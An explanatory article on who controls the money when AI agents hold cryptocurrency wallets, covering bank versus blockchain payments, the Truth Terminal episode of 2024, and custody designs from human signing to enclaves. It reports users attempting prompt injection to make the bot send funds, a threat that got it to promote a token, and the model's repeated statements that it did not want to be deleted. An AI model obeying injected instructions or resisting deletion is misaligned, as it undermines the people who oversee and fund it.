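# AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets, and who can control their money

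## How does controlling money on a blockchain differ from having a bank account?

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks such as sending messages or making payments. Some agents can hold and spend cryptocurrency, which is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep identical copies of and no single company runs. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes agents that swap tokens, lend and make payments without a person approving each transaction, though most work under preset limits on what they may spend and do. A bank knows whose money it holds and can stop a payment. Whether anyone can do the same with an agent's cryptocurrency depends largely on who has the secret number needed to move it.

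### A budget and a last check

Suppose a market research firm gives an AI agent $1,000 a month to buy data and rent computing time. The firm is the principal, the party the agent acts for. The operator is the party that runs the agent's software and can switch it off. The firm may be the operator too, or it may rent the agent from another company that operates it.

Either way the firm has a principal-agent problem, because it has handed decisions to something whose information and aims may differ from its own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) called the resulting losses agency costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on committing itself to act in the principal's interest, and the damage from the bad decisions that still occur. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the two standard sources of such problems to AI systems.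 These are hidden information (what the agent is like before it gets the job) and hidden action (what it does afterwards, unobserved). The principal can supervise the agent, but this is expensive. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that the cost usually rises with the complexity of the task and the agent's discretion, and that the performance measures a principal relies on can mislead. A principal can also give a human manager pay that rises with results. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that remedy doesn't work on an AI agent, which leaves human review and built-in limits.

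Control of the money is one such limit, and it still works when review has failed. The firm may be unable to judge whether the data was worth buying, but it can decline to top up the account next month. Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* argued that when a company pays cash out to its shareholders, its managers lose some of their power and more often have to raise new money, which exposes them to monitoring by the capital markets. An agent that must ask for each instalment is in roughly the same position. The analogy is loose, since Jensen's managers had interests of their own and an AI agent may have none. Still, a faulty or hijacked agent does less harm with an empty account than with a full one, whether or not it has interests. Withholding money cannot recover what the agent has already spent, and it fails if the agent has funds that the principal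 cannot reach.

### One payment through a bank

Say the agent now owes a data seller $50. If the money is in a bank, the bank identified its customer long before this payment. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the manual that US bank examiners use. Under the rules in its *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. These are know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The customer must be a person, which in law includes a company, and when an agent opens an account for somebody else, the bank must identify whoever the account is for. So the account belongs to the firm, and the software is only a way for the firm to give instructions.

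The agent sends its order and the bank decides whether to carry it out. Under New York's commercial code, as published by the New York State Senate, a bank can reject an order by giving notice that it will not execute it, but cannot reject an order it has already accepted (*Rejection of Payment Order*). The sender can cancel before acceptance if the bank still has a reasonable chance to act on the cancellation (*Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*). After acceptance, the sender needs the bank's agreement or a payment system rule that allows cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, it can be cancelled only if nobody authorised the payment or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid the wrong party or paid too much. That bank may then recover the money from the recipient, as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows.

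So bank payments can't always be reversed. If the agent bought a useless data set at the agreed price, nothing on that list helps the firm. But a bank is an identifiable party with the power to intervene. Banks watch payments, report suspicious ones and can stop or reverse them when there is cause, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, explains in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026). They can also freeze the whole account. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, call this a chokepoint, and governments also use it when they require banks to act.

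### The same payment on a blockchain

On a blockchain, the agent needs a private key, which is a very large random number. Software uses it to compute a public key, and uses the public key to compute an address, which works like an account number that anyone may see. Nobody can work back from the address to the private key. Wu finds most agent activity on Ethereum and networks built on top of it. An Ethereum private key is 64 hexadecimal characters long. According to *Ethereum accounts*, part of the network's documentation, the address is the last 20 bytes of a hash (a fixed-length digest) of the public key.

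No one issues these numbers. A bank keeps a list of accounts and hands out the numbers so that no two customers share one. There are roughly 10^77 possible private keys, so software that picks one properly at random will in practice never pick one that somebody else has, and nobody needs to keep a list. Garreau's *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* notes that even a computer with no internet connection can create a valid account. Ethereum's guide for beginners, *How to create an Ethereum account*, says that no third party issues accounts and no central registry stores them. An AI agent that can run code can therefore have an address almost at once, without applying to anyone, though the address is empty until somebody sends it money.

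The coins never leave the ledger, and whoever has the private key can move them. The network has no other test of ownership. To pay the data seller, the agent's software writes a short message containing the seller's address, the amount, a fee and a running count of the account's past transactions. It signs the message by computing a number from the message and the private key, then broadcasts the signed message. Any computer on the network can work out from the signature which address sent the message, without seeing the key. It also checks that the balance covers the payment and that the count is correct, so that nobody can replay an old payment.

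The message has no field for a name. A signature looks the same whether a person or an AI agent made it, and a thief who has copied the key can produce a valid one. Basic accounts of this kind also have no help desk, and Garreau warns that a user who loses both the key and its recovery phrase loses the account.

The seller can't rely on the $50 immediately, because the payer could sign the same coins over to someone else. A bank prevents this by keeping the only ledger. *Bitcoin*, the paper that introduced the first cryptocurrency, proposed replacing the bank with a public record of every transaction. Transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the one before it. Producing a block takes a great deal of computation (proof of work), and the computers on the network treat the longest chain of blocks as the true one. To undo a payment, the payer must redo the block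 that contains it and every later block, and do so faster than everyone else extends the chain.

Nakamoto calculated the attacker's chance of catching up. Let p be the probability that honest computers find the next block and q the probability that the attacker does. If q is smaller than p, the chance of ever making up a deficit of z blocks is (q/p)^z, which shrinks quickly as z grows. The full calculation also allows for blocks the attacker prepared in secret while the seller waited. With a tenth of the network's computing power, the attacker then has about a 20% chance of success if the seller waits for one further block, and about a 0.09% chance if the seller waits for five. Against an attacker with 30% of the computing power, the seller would have to wait for 24 blocks to bring the risk below 0.1%. An attacker with half or more eventually catches up, however long the seller waits.

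A Bitcoin payment is thus never strictly final, but its reversal becomes too unlikely to worry about. Even a successful attacker can only take back his own recent payments, because he cannot sign for anybody else's coins. Ethereum has replaced proof of work with proof of stake, in which participants put up coins instead of computing power, so these odds do not apply there. If the firm's agent pays the wrong address, no authority on either network can cancel the transfer, and the firm has to ask the recipient to send the money back.

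### Wallets, stablecoins and smart contracts

All this applies to someone who holds their own key, but many users don't. A wallet is the software or service through which a person or program uses an account. In a hosted wallet, a company holds the keys for its customer and signs on request. This arrangement is much like having a bank account, since the company can refuse to sign and regulators commonly require it to identify its customers. In a self-hosted wallet, which regulators call "unhosted", no outside company holds the keys. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines unhosted wallets in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) as those whose user has exclusive control over the access keys.

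Companies also run on-ramps, where people change ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and off-ramps, where they change it back. Exchanges serve as both. If the data seller wants to pay rent with the $50 and the landlord wants dollars in a bank account, the money has to pass through an off-ramp, whatever kind of wallet the agent used.

Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, swing in price, which makes them awkward for a program on a fixed budget. Wu finds that agents mostly pay in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer commonly takes in dollars, creates the same number of tokens and keeps the dollars in bank deposits and short-term government debt. FATF put stablecoins backed by ordinary currency in this way at 95% of the stablecoin market in October 2025. Most of the rest are backed by other cryptocurrencies, and a few rely on a formula that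 expands and shrinks the supply. The whole market was worth about $320 billion at the end of May 2026, which BIS compares with trillions of dollars in bank deposits. BIS also notes that stablecoins sometimes trade slightly off their target price. Typically only the issuer's direct customers, mostly exchanges and institutions, can redeem tokens for dollars, so an agent that received its tokens from somebody else would have to sell them to a third party.

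A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out according to its code. It has an address but no private key, so its code alone determines what it pays out. On Ethereum, a contract runs only when a transaction triggers it. The code at a contract's address does not change once it is on the blockchain. A firm could therefore place the $1,000 in a contract that releases at most $50 a day, and the agent could not get past the limit. A mistake in the code would be just as hard to remove. Stablecoins also run on smart contracts, and many issuers' contracts let them freeze the tokens at a given address.

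### No gatekeeper, no name, no reversal

People who say that nobody controls cryptocurrency tend to conflate three separate properties. First, a payment needs only the consent of whoever holds the key. Computers on the network have to process it, but no particular computer is essential, and Nakamoto observed that a transaction that reaches many of them will get into a block before long even if it misses others. Second, the network attaches no name to an address. Third, nobody can reverse a settled transfer. Each property can hold without the others, as the agent's $50 shows.

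| Where the $50 is | Who can block the payment | Who knows the payer's name | Who can undo it once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | The bank | The banks, on narrow grounds |
| Hosted wallet | The company that holds the keys | The company, if it checks identity | Nobody, once the transfer is on the blockchain |
| Self-hosted wallet with bitcoin or ether | Nobody except the keyholder | Nobody, unless something links the address to a person | Nobody |
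| Self-hosted wallet with a stablecoin | The issuer, if it has a freeze power and uses it in time | Nobody, unless something links the address to a person | Nobody, though the issuer may be able to freeze the tokens where they arrive |

A firm could publish its agent's address on its website, so that everybody knew whose money it was, and still nobody could refuse a payment from it. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts generally cannot be frozen and transactions cannot be halted, which is a fair description of the third row. But they acknowledge that stablecoin issuers and companies that hold keys have some control, and if Wu is right about which tokens agents use, much of agents' money falls in the other rows.

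Anyone can also read a blockchain's ledger, whereas a bank's payment records are hidden from the public. On most blockchains, the public can see the amount of every payment and the addresses involved, but not who is behind them. Nakamoto compared this to the tape of a stock exchange, which shows the time and size of each trade without naming the parties. The addresses are pseudonyms, which give less privacy than anonymity because once somebody connects an address to a person, they can trace that person's entire history at that address.

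This helps the firm supervise the agent, because it can watch each payment leave the agent's address as it happens, without relying on the agent's own account of what it did. The ledger doesn't show whether the data was any good. The firm also has to know which addresses to watch. If the agent moves money from a known address to a new one, anyone can see the transfer, but if a stranger pays the agent's new address directly, nothing on the ledger connects that address to the agent. Marino and Juels add that outsiders may struggle to tell an agent's transactions from a human's. If the firm has no key to the wallet, it would see the whole $1,000 leave and where it went, but might have no means of its own to stop the transfer.

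## What happened when Truth Terminal became rich in 2024?

In October 2024, strangers sent cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars at market prices to the address of Truth Terminal, an AI bot that posted crude jokes on X (formerly Twitter). The man who built the bot managed its wallet, and the bot could not spend anything without him. The Donut's *Science & Emerging Tech* (2024) nevertheless called it "the first known autonomous AI millionaire in history", and several other outlets made similar claims.

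### The bot and its editor

Andy Ayrey is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, according to The Information. Early in 2024 he set two copies of Claude Opus, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to talk to each other indefinitely, and posted the transcripts on a website called Infinite Backrooms. There were 9,000 conversations, according to a March 2025 profile of him in Pirate Wires. In one of them, the two copies made up a mock religion about "goatse", a notorious shock image from the early web.

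Ayrey then fine-tuned Llama 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, by training it further on text that came mainly from his conversations with Claude. He told Pirate Wires that he was trying to make a copy of himself, but a coding mistake filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model was obscene and fixated on goatse, and it often wrote that it did not want to be deleted. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he told Zarinah Agnew that the training data was perhaps 500 megabytes. The bot began posting on X in June 2024, according to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*, or in July, according to Pirate Wires.

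Ayrey told Agnew that he selects among the model's alternative continuations of a text, picks out the salient parts and generates more text from there. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* reported that the developer reviewed posts and released them selectively. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024) described a looser arrangement that October, in which the bot could post what it liked but Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts it replied to. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he put no messages into its prompts.

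These accounts disagree about how strict the review was, but they could all be true of someone who edits without writing. Ayrey also told Pirate Wires that he kept the bot from posting some material.

### Andreessen's $50,000

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers, and in July he negotiated with it in public. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported that the bot asked for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for further training and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The bot also announced a plan to launch a token and, according to the Daily Dot, suggested a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed to a one-time grant of $50,000 and asked for a bitcoin address.

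According to Moneycessity's *This AI Just Changed Investing Forever*, the bot posted a wallet address with the word "reflections" stuck on the end. Ayrey then posted the correct version and said he'd had to trim it. A later account, MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, published in June 2026, says the bot invented an address and Ayrey hurriedly set up a real wallet. Ayrey's words at the time are better evidence, but in both versions a person had to fix the payment details. If the model had invented an address, nobody would have had its private key, so nobody could have spent money sent there.

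Andreessen sent a grant of 0.866 bitcoin. The Daily Dot wrote that it went "to the bot—or to Ayrey", and could not tell whether the bot had any means of using the wallet. Whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. The public ledger showed these transfers, but not whether the bot or a person made them.

### A coin that somebody else made

A memecoin is a token that carries no claim on any asset and whose price depends on attention. Lazar describes swarms of automated accounts on X that look for popular jokes and promote new coins named after them. Somebody first launched a coin in honour of Fi, another AI account, but it did not become popular. Around 10 October, somebody created Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) on Pump.fun, a website for launching tokens on the Solana blockchain. The name came from Truth Terminal's posts.

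Lazar wrote that an unidentified person had created the coin, and MDZ was still calling the creator an anonymous programmer in 2026. Ayrey is an obvious suspect because he had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. Andreessen denied any connection to GOAT, according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article by the blockchain analysis company Arkham.

On 12 October the bot's account gave out a Solana address after an X user asked where to send the bot some GOAT. Arkham said the bot had created a wallet. According to MDZ, Ayrey created the wallet, published the address and never gave the bot access. MDZ's version fits better with what Ayrey later said about the wallet. If Ayrey was choosing which posts the bot replied to, as Lazar reported, the address is also unlikely to have gone out without his involvement.

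Users sent Truth Terminal about 1.93 million GOAT, roughly 0.2% of the supply. The bot then promoted the coin heavily, "like a boiler-room stock trader", as The Information put it. The endorsement was plausibly unprompted, given what Ayrey had trained the model on, but he still approved it for publication. GOAT's market capitalisation, meaning its price times the number of tokens, passed $300 million six days after the launch, according to Arkham. Pirate Wires put the peak at $1.3 billion.

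People soon sent other tokens too, since an ordinary blockchain address cannot refuse a deposit. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compared the wallet to a billboard, because anyone promoting a coin could send some to the address, where people watching the wallet would notice the name. Within two weeks the wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them without any real value.

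So an AI account can quickly attract money from strangers. But many of these strangers were buying publicity with tokens that had cost them almost nothing to make. Someone who has just created a billion tokens can give away half and still profit if one post on X raises the price of the rest.

### A millionaire at 52 cents

Truth Terminal's status as the first "AI millionaire" rested on the market price of 1.93 million GOAT tokens. On 20 October, GOAT reached $0.52, which put their value at $1,003,600. Five days earlier, Arkham had valued the same tokens at about $635,000, or 33 cents each. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, reported a new record for GOAT on 24 October.

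| October 2024 | Price of GOAT | Value of 1.93 million GOAT | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | $0.33 | $635,000 | Arkham |
| 20th | $0.52 | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 21st, low | $0.21 | $405,000 | The Defiant |
| 24th, high | $0.88 | $1.7 million | Unchained |

The fall on the 21st began after the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Traders who believed that an AI never makes typos decided that a person must be writing the posts. They sold, and the price dropped by nearly 60%. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it had just read. In the same round of statements he disclosed that he controlled the wallet, and three days later GOAT hit its record. Many things move the price of a memecoin, but these buyers seem to have cared much more about whether a machine wrote the posts than about whether it controlled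 the money.

Even the $1 million was a paper value, calculated by multiplying the holding by the latest price. This assumes that somebody will buy all of it at that price, but the last buyer may have bought only a small amount. Memecoins often trade against a pool, a smart contract that holds both tokens and money and sets its price by the ratio between them. Under the most common rule, ignoring fees, the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money must stay the same after every trade.

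In a hypothetical pool of 10 million GOAT and $5.2 million, the price is $0.52 per GOAT. If a seller adds 1.93 million GOAT, the pool holds 11.93 million, and its dollars must fall to about $4.36 million to keep the product of the two amounts constant. The seller receives the difference, about $841,000, and the price falls to under 37 cents. In general, selling n tokens into a pool of N brings in N/(N + n) of their paper value. In a pool a tenth of the size, the same sale brings in only about $343,000 and the price falls to 6 cents. This formula leaves out other holders, who may also panic when they see the best-known wallet selling.

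Lazar thought that by 25 October enough people were trading GOAT that the bot could sell its holding for a good part of its value. He may well have been right, but GOAT was a small part of the total. Unchained counted about $1.4 million in GOAT on 24 October and $8 million in other tokens, including one called SCOOP. Fans had found an outline for a coin of that name in the old Claude transcripts, including a line in which the speaker asks for half the supply. Somebody created the coin and sent half the supply to the wallet, where it was worth over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. When one wallet holds half of a coin's supply, the price comes from trading in the other half, and there is no reason to think that the market could absorb twice as many tokens.

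By January 2025, Truth Terminal's wallet held more than 500 tokens with a combined paper value of $43 million, according to Vasileva (2025) in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*. Over $25 million of that was in BORI, a donated token. Vasileva wrote that nobody could readily sell these tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

MDZ gives a higher figure, $66 million, as the value of the bot's GOAT when the coin peaked. This can't be right. There are about a billion GOAT, so a market capitalisation of $1.3 billion means a price of around $1.30, and the bot's 1.93 million tokens would have been worth $2.5 million. If the $66 million figure is sound at all, it must count everything in the wallet at that day's prices, including all the coins that promoters had sent.

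### Who could move the money

In October 2024, Ayrey wrote on X that Truth Terminal's wallet "is managed by me", according to a translation in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He said he would transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them. Blockworks reported that the bot had no power to sign transactions.

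Many users also tried to make the bot send them money through prompt injection, which means writing text that tricks a model into following the writer's instructions. Lazar called this pointless because the bot could "only act through Ayrey". Similar pressure did work on its posts. Pirate Wires reports that the bot once tweeted about a token because another account had threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. That suggests Ayrey's review of posts was fairly loose. The wallet was safer because a tweet could not move any tokens.

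On 23 October the bot's account posted, "I have no personal autonomy, because I have no wallet". Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, replied that the bot did seem to have a wallet, but one that its human creator fully controlled. He offered to help set up another that the bot could use itself. In reply, the bot asked about the species of somebody called Russell. Traders guessed that Russell was Armstrong's dog and bought a dog-themed token named RUSSELL, and its price rose. Armstrong repeated his offer to help set up a wallet.

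The complaint is weak evidence by itself, since this model wrote about wanting its freedom regardless of its finances. But Ayrey and outside observers said roughly the same thing, that there was a wallet in the bot's name and the bot could not use it.

MDZ is the main source that suggests otherwise, and only for the earlier bitcoin wallet. It reports that Ayrey gave the bot's system access to that wallet, and that the bot's first purchase was a $1,000 payment to Ayrey for the use of an image generator. This contradicts Lazar's unqualified statement, and MDZ's mistake about the $66 million is a reason for caution. Even if the report is true, Ayrey had set up the wallet and the access, and he received the payment, so the bot's spending was not beyond his control.

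The press stories about an autonomous millionaire confused autonomy in posting with autonomy in spending. The model wrote its own posts, within limits that Ayrey set, and those posts moved markets. The Donut wrote that Ayrey had set the bot up to operate autonomously on "certain crypto blockchain systems", but nothing that Ayrey, Lazar or Blockworks described supports that claim for the Solana wallet. Arkham was more careful, calling the bot semi-autonomous and acknowledging that it relied on people to set up its wallet. It then predicted that agents would hire freelancers and pay for their own servers.

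Ayrey could access the tokens without going through a bank, but the bot could access them only through Ayrey, who could refuse any payment. Lazar described him as "the agent's agent", a person who acted for the bot after consulting it. This reverses the usual principal-agent relationship but still creates the usual conflict of interest. Ayrey personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 on 25 October, while he decided which posts about GOAT the public would see. He said that other people had given him the tokens, that he had passed some on to friends and AI researchers, and that he had made no trades since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. Donors had to rely on his word that he would treat the bot's wallet with the same restraint.

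A bot without the keys to a wallet can still influence the person who has them. Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf through "the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". Ayrey could always say no, though a more capable model might have more influence.

Lazar also saw a risk in how agents interact, regardless of who holds their keys. GOAT rose partly because Truth Terminal, Fi and the promotional bots reacted to one another, and he doubted that anyone could predict such interactions by studying one agent at a time. He expected more sudden market swings like the "flash crashes" that came with high-frequency trading. The RUSSELL episode, in which one odd question moved a price, makes this worry plausible. Lazar still opposed shutting such experiments down, partly because he thought AI activity in markets would be very hard to identify. He also argued that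 small shocks could show which safeguards work before larger ones arrive. He asked whether the law should treat an agent as a separate entity if it could support itself for years from its own resources. Truth Terminal was far from doing so, since it depended on Ayrey for every payment.

### The hijacking and the foundation

On 29 October a hacker, whom Pirate Wires places in Australia, took over Ayrey's own X account and used it for "rugging people", which means promoting a token and then selling out at the expense of those who bought it. Ayrey said the proceeds went to online casinos. The hacker did not need the key to Truth Terminal's wallet to make money this way, because crypto traders were watching Ayrey's account closely.

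Vasileva reported in January that the bot's original wallet had sent its Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts, to a new address. The owner of a basic blockchain account can't change the key and keep the same address. An owner who fears that somebody has copied the key, or who wants to hand control to somebody else, therefore has to move everything to a new address. Vasileva does not say which reason applied here, but either way somebody with the old key had to sign the transfer.

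By then the wallet had become a legal problem for Ayrey. A review had found him legally responsible for the wallet, the bot's intellectual property and its general management, according to Pandey (2025), in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*. Vasileva writes that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. He could have owed tax on millions of dollars more than the assets would ever sell for.

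On 23 January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the wallet and the intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarised his statement. Ayrey and a financial committee had discussed how to sell some tokens without upsetting the market. On 21 January they sold part of the Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the price. Vasileva put the sale at 15 million Fartcoin, which would be worth about $22 million at her quoted price of $1.45. Neither account gives the amount the buyer paid. Some of the proceeds went towards buying more GOAT, and the foundation could also use its money to hire staff, make grants and buy computer hardware.

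In this sale, people chose the asset, the buyer and the terms. Ayrey called the foundation a short-term solution and said the ultimate goal was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity. Two months later, Pirate Wires reported that the foundation let the AI enter into contracts with the help of human custodians, so it still needed people to act for it.

MDZ's account from June 2026 describes a non-profit foundation called the Truth Collective, apparently the same body, which administers the assets. Programmers were still creating memecoins and sending some to the bot in the hope of a mention. MDZ gives the disputed $66 million peak but no current value for the holdings. It says the bot can't spend a cent because no legal system has a way to deal with an AI that has money. The law explains why a human institution needs to own the assets, but the blockchain would accept a payment from Truth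 Terminal just as it would one from Ayrey if somebody gave the bot's software the key.

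## Who holds the keys when an AI agent has a wallet?

A developer can give an agent's software a private key, which lets the agent pay anyone without anyone's approval. Coinbase and Circle, the issuer of the dollar stablecoin USDC, offer wallets for AI agents that keep the key where the agent can't read it and let the customer set limits on payments. So "an agent with a wallet" can mean a program with full control of its money or one that can only send requests to someone else. People also used the phrase for Truth Terminal, a chatbot that could spend nothing without its creator, Andy Ayrey.

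Suppose again that a market research firm wants an agent to spend $1,000 a month on data. The firm can choose among at least five arrangements, which differ in who controls the money.

### A person signs for the agent

In the most cautious arrangement, the agent fills in the seller's address and the amount, and a person at the firm checks the payment and signs it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, places agents on a range. At one end they only read the ledger, further along they draft transactions for someone else to approve, and near the far end they sign for themselves. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that turn a plain request, such as swapping one ether for USDC, into a transaction, often with a confirmation step to prevent expensive mistakes.

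The person with the key can stop any payment by not signing it. If another company operates the agent and goes out of business, the firm still has its money. But if the firm's only keyholder disappears and nobody has a copy of the key, the firm can't move the money.

Having a person sign every payment also takes a lot of attention. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Coinbase's announcement of a product for agents, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) complained that agents get stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision. They were selling an alternative, but they have a point about small payments. Circle supports payments as small as a millionth of a dollar. At that size, $1,000 covers a billion payments, and a person approving one every second would need more than 31 years to approve them all. Even with a hundred requests a day for a few cents each, most people would probably start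 clicking "approve" without reading. Human signing makes more sense for rare, large payments.

### The agent gets access to an exchange account

In June 2026 Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, which connects an AI app such as ChatGPT or Claude to a customer's existing exchange account. The agent has no private key and signs nothing. It sends orders to Coinbase, which carries them out with assets it already holds for the customer. The agent is like an employee with limited authority over a company's bank account. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argued that companies should want this arrangement, since an agent may need only permission to spend, while the treasury keeps the money in one place.

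The agent can trade, move money between the customer's own portfolios and pay for data, but Coinbase gives it no tool for withdrawing crypto or cash. It pays for data through x402, an open protocol that lets software pay for things as part of an ordinary web request. Each payment is limited to 5 USDC and can go only to a provider on Coinbase's list. So a hijacked agent can't send the whole balance to a stranger, though it can still lose money through bad trades, including trades in derivatives.

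Coinbase advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and put in only what they are willing to risk. At launch, Coinbase compared the product to giving somebody a gift card instead of a bank account. That comparison is fair for a separate portfolio with a small balance, but not for the other option, which was to let the agent use the customer's main account.

Coinbase added further controls on 11 November 2026. Customers can now cap the size of each trade and the total traded over 24 hours. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), they can also set an "auto-stop", which halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage of its value. Trading resumes only when the customer turns it back on. Coinbase also advertised a control over which products an agent may trade, but it had not yet launched, according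 to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*.

The customer can revoke the agent's access in the account's security settings. Coinbase warns that deleting the chat or the agent's local instructions doesn't revoke access. If the company that runs the AI app disappears, the customer can still log in to Coinbase. The customer and Coinbase can see every order, but the public can see only what reaches a blockchain, such as the x402 payments, which go through Coinbase's network, Base.

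### A company keeps the key and signs within limits

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, launched on 11 February 2026, give an AI agent its own blockchain address. Reppel and Nickerson wrote that Coinbase keeps the private keys in enclaves, sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read if the hardware works as designed. When the agent requests a payment, Coinbase checks it against the customer's spending limits and US sanctions lists, and only payments that pass go to the blockchain.

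The main purpose is to keep the key away from the AI model. A model works from text called its context, which may include the customer's instructions, web pages and messages from strangers. If the key were in that text, somebody might get the model to output it. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* describes the same design, a managed wallet with no private keys in the agent's context. The agent logs in with a one-time code sent by email.

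Circle's Agent Stack, a set of tools for agents that make payments, splits the wallet's key into two shares, according to Circle's *Agent Wallets*. Signing requires both shares, and the agent never sees either. This is a form of multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs.

Two parties can sign with a private key that neither of them has. In a simplified example, the key is x = a + b, where one party has a and the other has b. To make a Schnorr signature, a common type, a signer computes s = k + ex, where k is a fresh random number and e is a number derived from the message and from public values. Each party can choose part of k, so that k = k₁ + k₂. The first then computes k₁ + ea and the second computes k₂ + eb. These add up to k + ex, a valid signature, and nobody has to put x together. Two parties can do the same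 with the type of signature that ordinary Ethereum accounts use, but the exchange between them is more complicated.

Both companies say that the customer keeps custody. Reppel and Nickerson call their product "true self-custody", and Circle says it cannot move funds without the customer's authorisation. If so, customers have some protection that they lack when an exchange holds their coins. But FATF's definition of an unhosted wallet requires the user to have exclusive control of the keys. Control hardly seems exclusive when the company can block a transfer, and where signing needs two key shares, a company that holds one can prevent a payment by doing nothing.

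If the agent's operator disappears, the requests stop, but whoever can log in with the registered email address should still be able to use the wallet. If Coinbase or Circle disappeared, the problem would be bigger. The money would stay on the blockchain, but the customer would need some way to recover the key before they could move the money.

### The agent can read the key

A developer can create an ordinary blockchain account without using a wallet company and save the private key in a file on the server where the agent runs. The agent's software reads the file and signs payments on its own. Romandini and colleagues note that blockchain agents often need access to users' private keys, which makes the agents a target for attackers.

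Algithami calls the private key a "bearer asset" because, as with cash, whoever has it can spend it. Nobody can cancel a stolen key the way a web company can cancel a stolen password. If the firm suspects that somebody has copied the file, it has to use its own copy of the key to move the money to a new address before the thief takes it.

An agent that keeps its key in a file doesn't need a wallet company to sign its transactions, so no company's outage or refusal can stop it from signing. If the operator disappears, the agent can keep spending for as long as its server runs. If somebody then wipes the server and no other copy of the key exists, nobody can ever move the money left at that address.

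Many developers build agents with open frameworks, which are collections of ready-made software components. Examples include ElizaOS and AgentKit, which Coinbase released in 2024. Who controls the money depends on the wallet the developer connects to the framework, though ElizaOS has some checks of its own. According to Romandini and colleagues, it gives a proposed transaction a risk score based on the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks the transaction if the score falls below a threshold the developer can adjust.

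Checks like these can catch a bad trade, but they offer much less protection against an agent that can read the key and run other code. The network accepts any valid signature, whether or not the transaction went through ElizaOS's checks.

### Nobody outside the enclave can read the key

Coinbase uses enclaves to protect a customer's key from the agent. Developers can also put the agent's program inside an enclave to protect the key from the people who run the agent. When the program starts, it generates a random number as its private key. If the enclave works as designed, neither the developer nor any company that hosts the machine can ever read that number.

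To give outsiders a reason to believe this, the processor computes a hash of the program and signs a certificate containing the hash and the program's public key. Anyone with the published source code can recompute the hash and check that it matches. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a certificate can show that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance of forging one is negligible.

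This could have helped the people who sent tokens to Truth Terminal, who had only Ayrey's word that he would leave the holdings alone. A program in an enclave could have held the tokens under published rules, which donors could have checked before sending anything.

The certificate doesn't show that the program is any good or that its data is accurate. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a trusted computer can prove that a report came from a weather website, but not that it is raining. The program in the enclave may also be a small one that sends questions to a large AI model on another company's servers. That company could then change what the agent does without touching the enclave.

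Who can replace the program matters more. A developer who can install a new version that inherits the old one's key can install one that sends him the money. Allen and colleagues write that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only", and the same description would fit an agent with an unrestricted update mechanism. But if nobody can replace the program, nobody can correct it. The same survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency and calls for research into which of these dangers are realistic.

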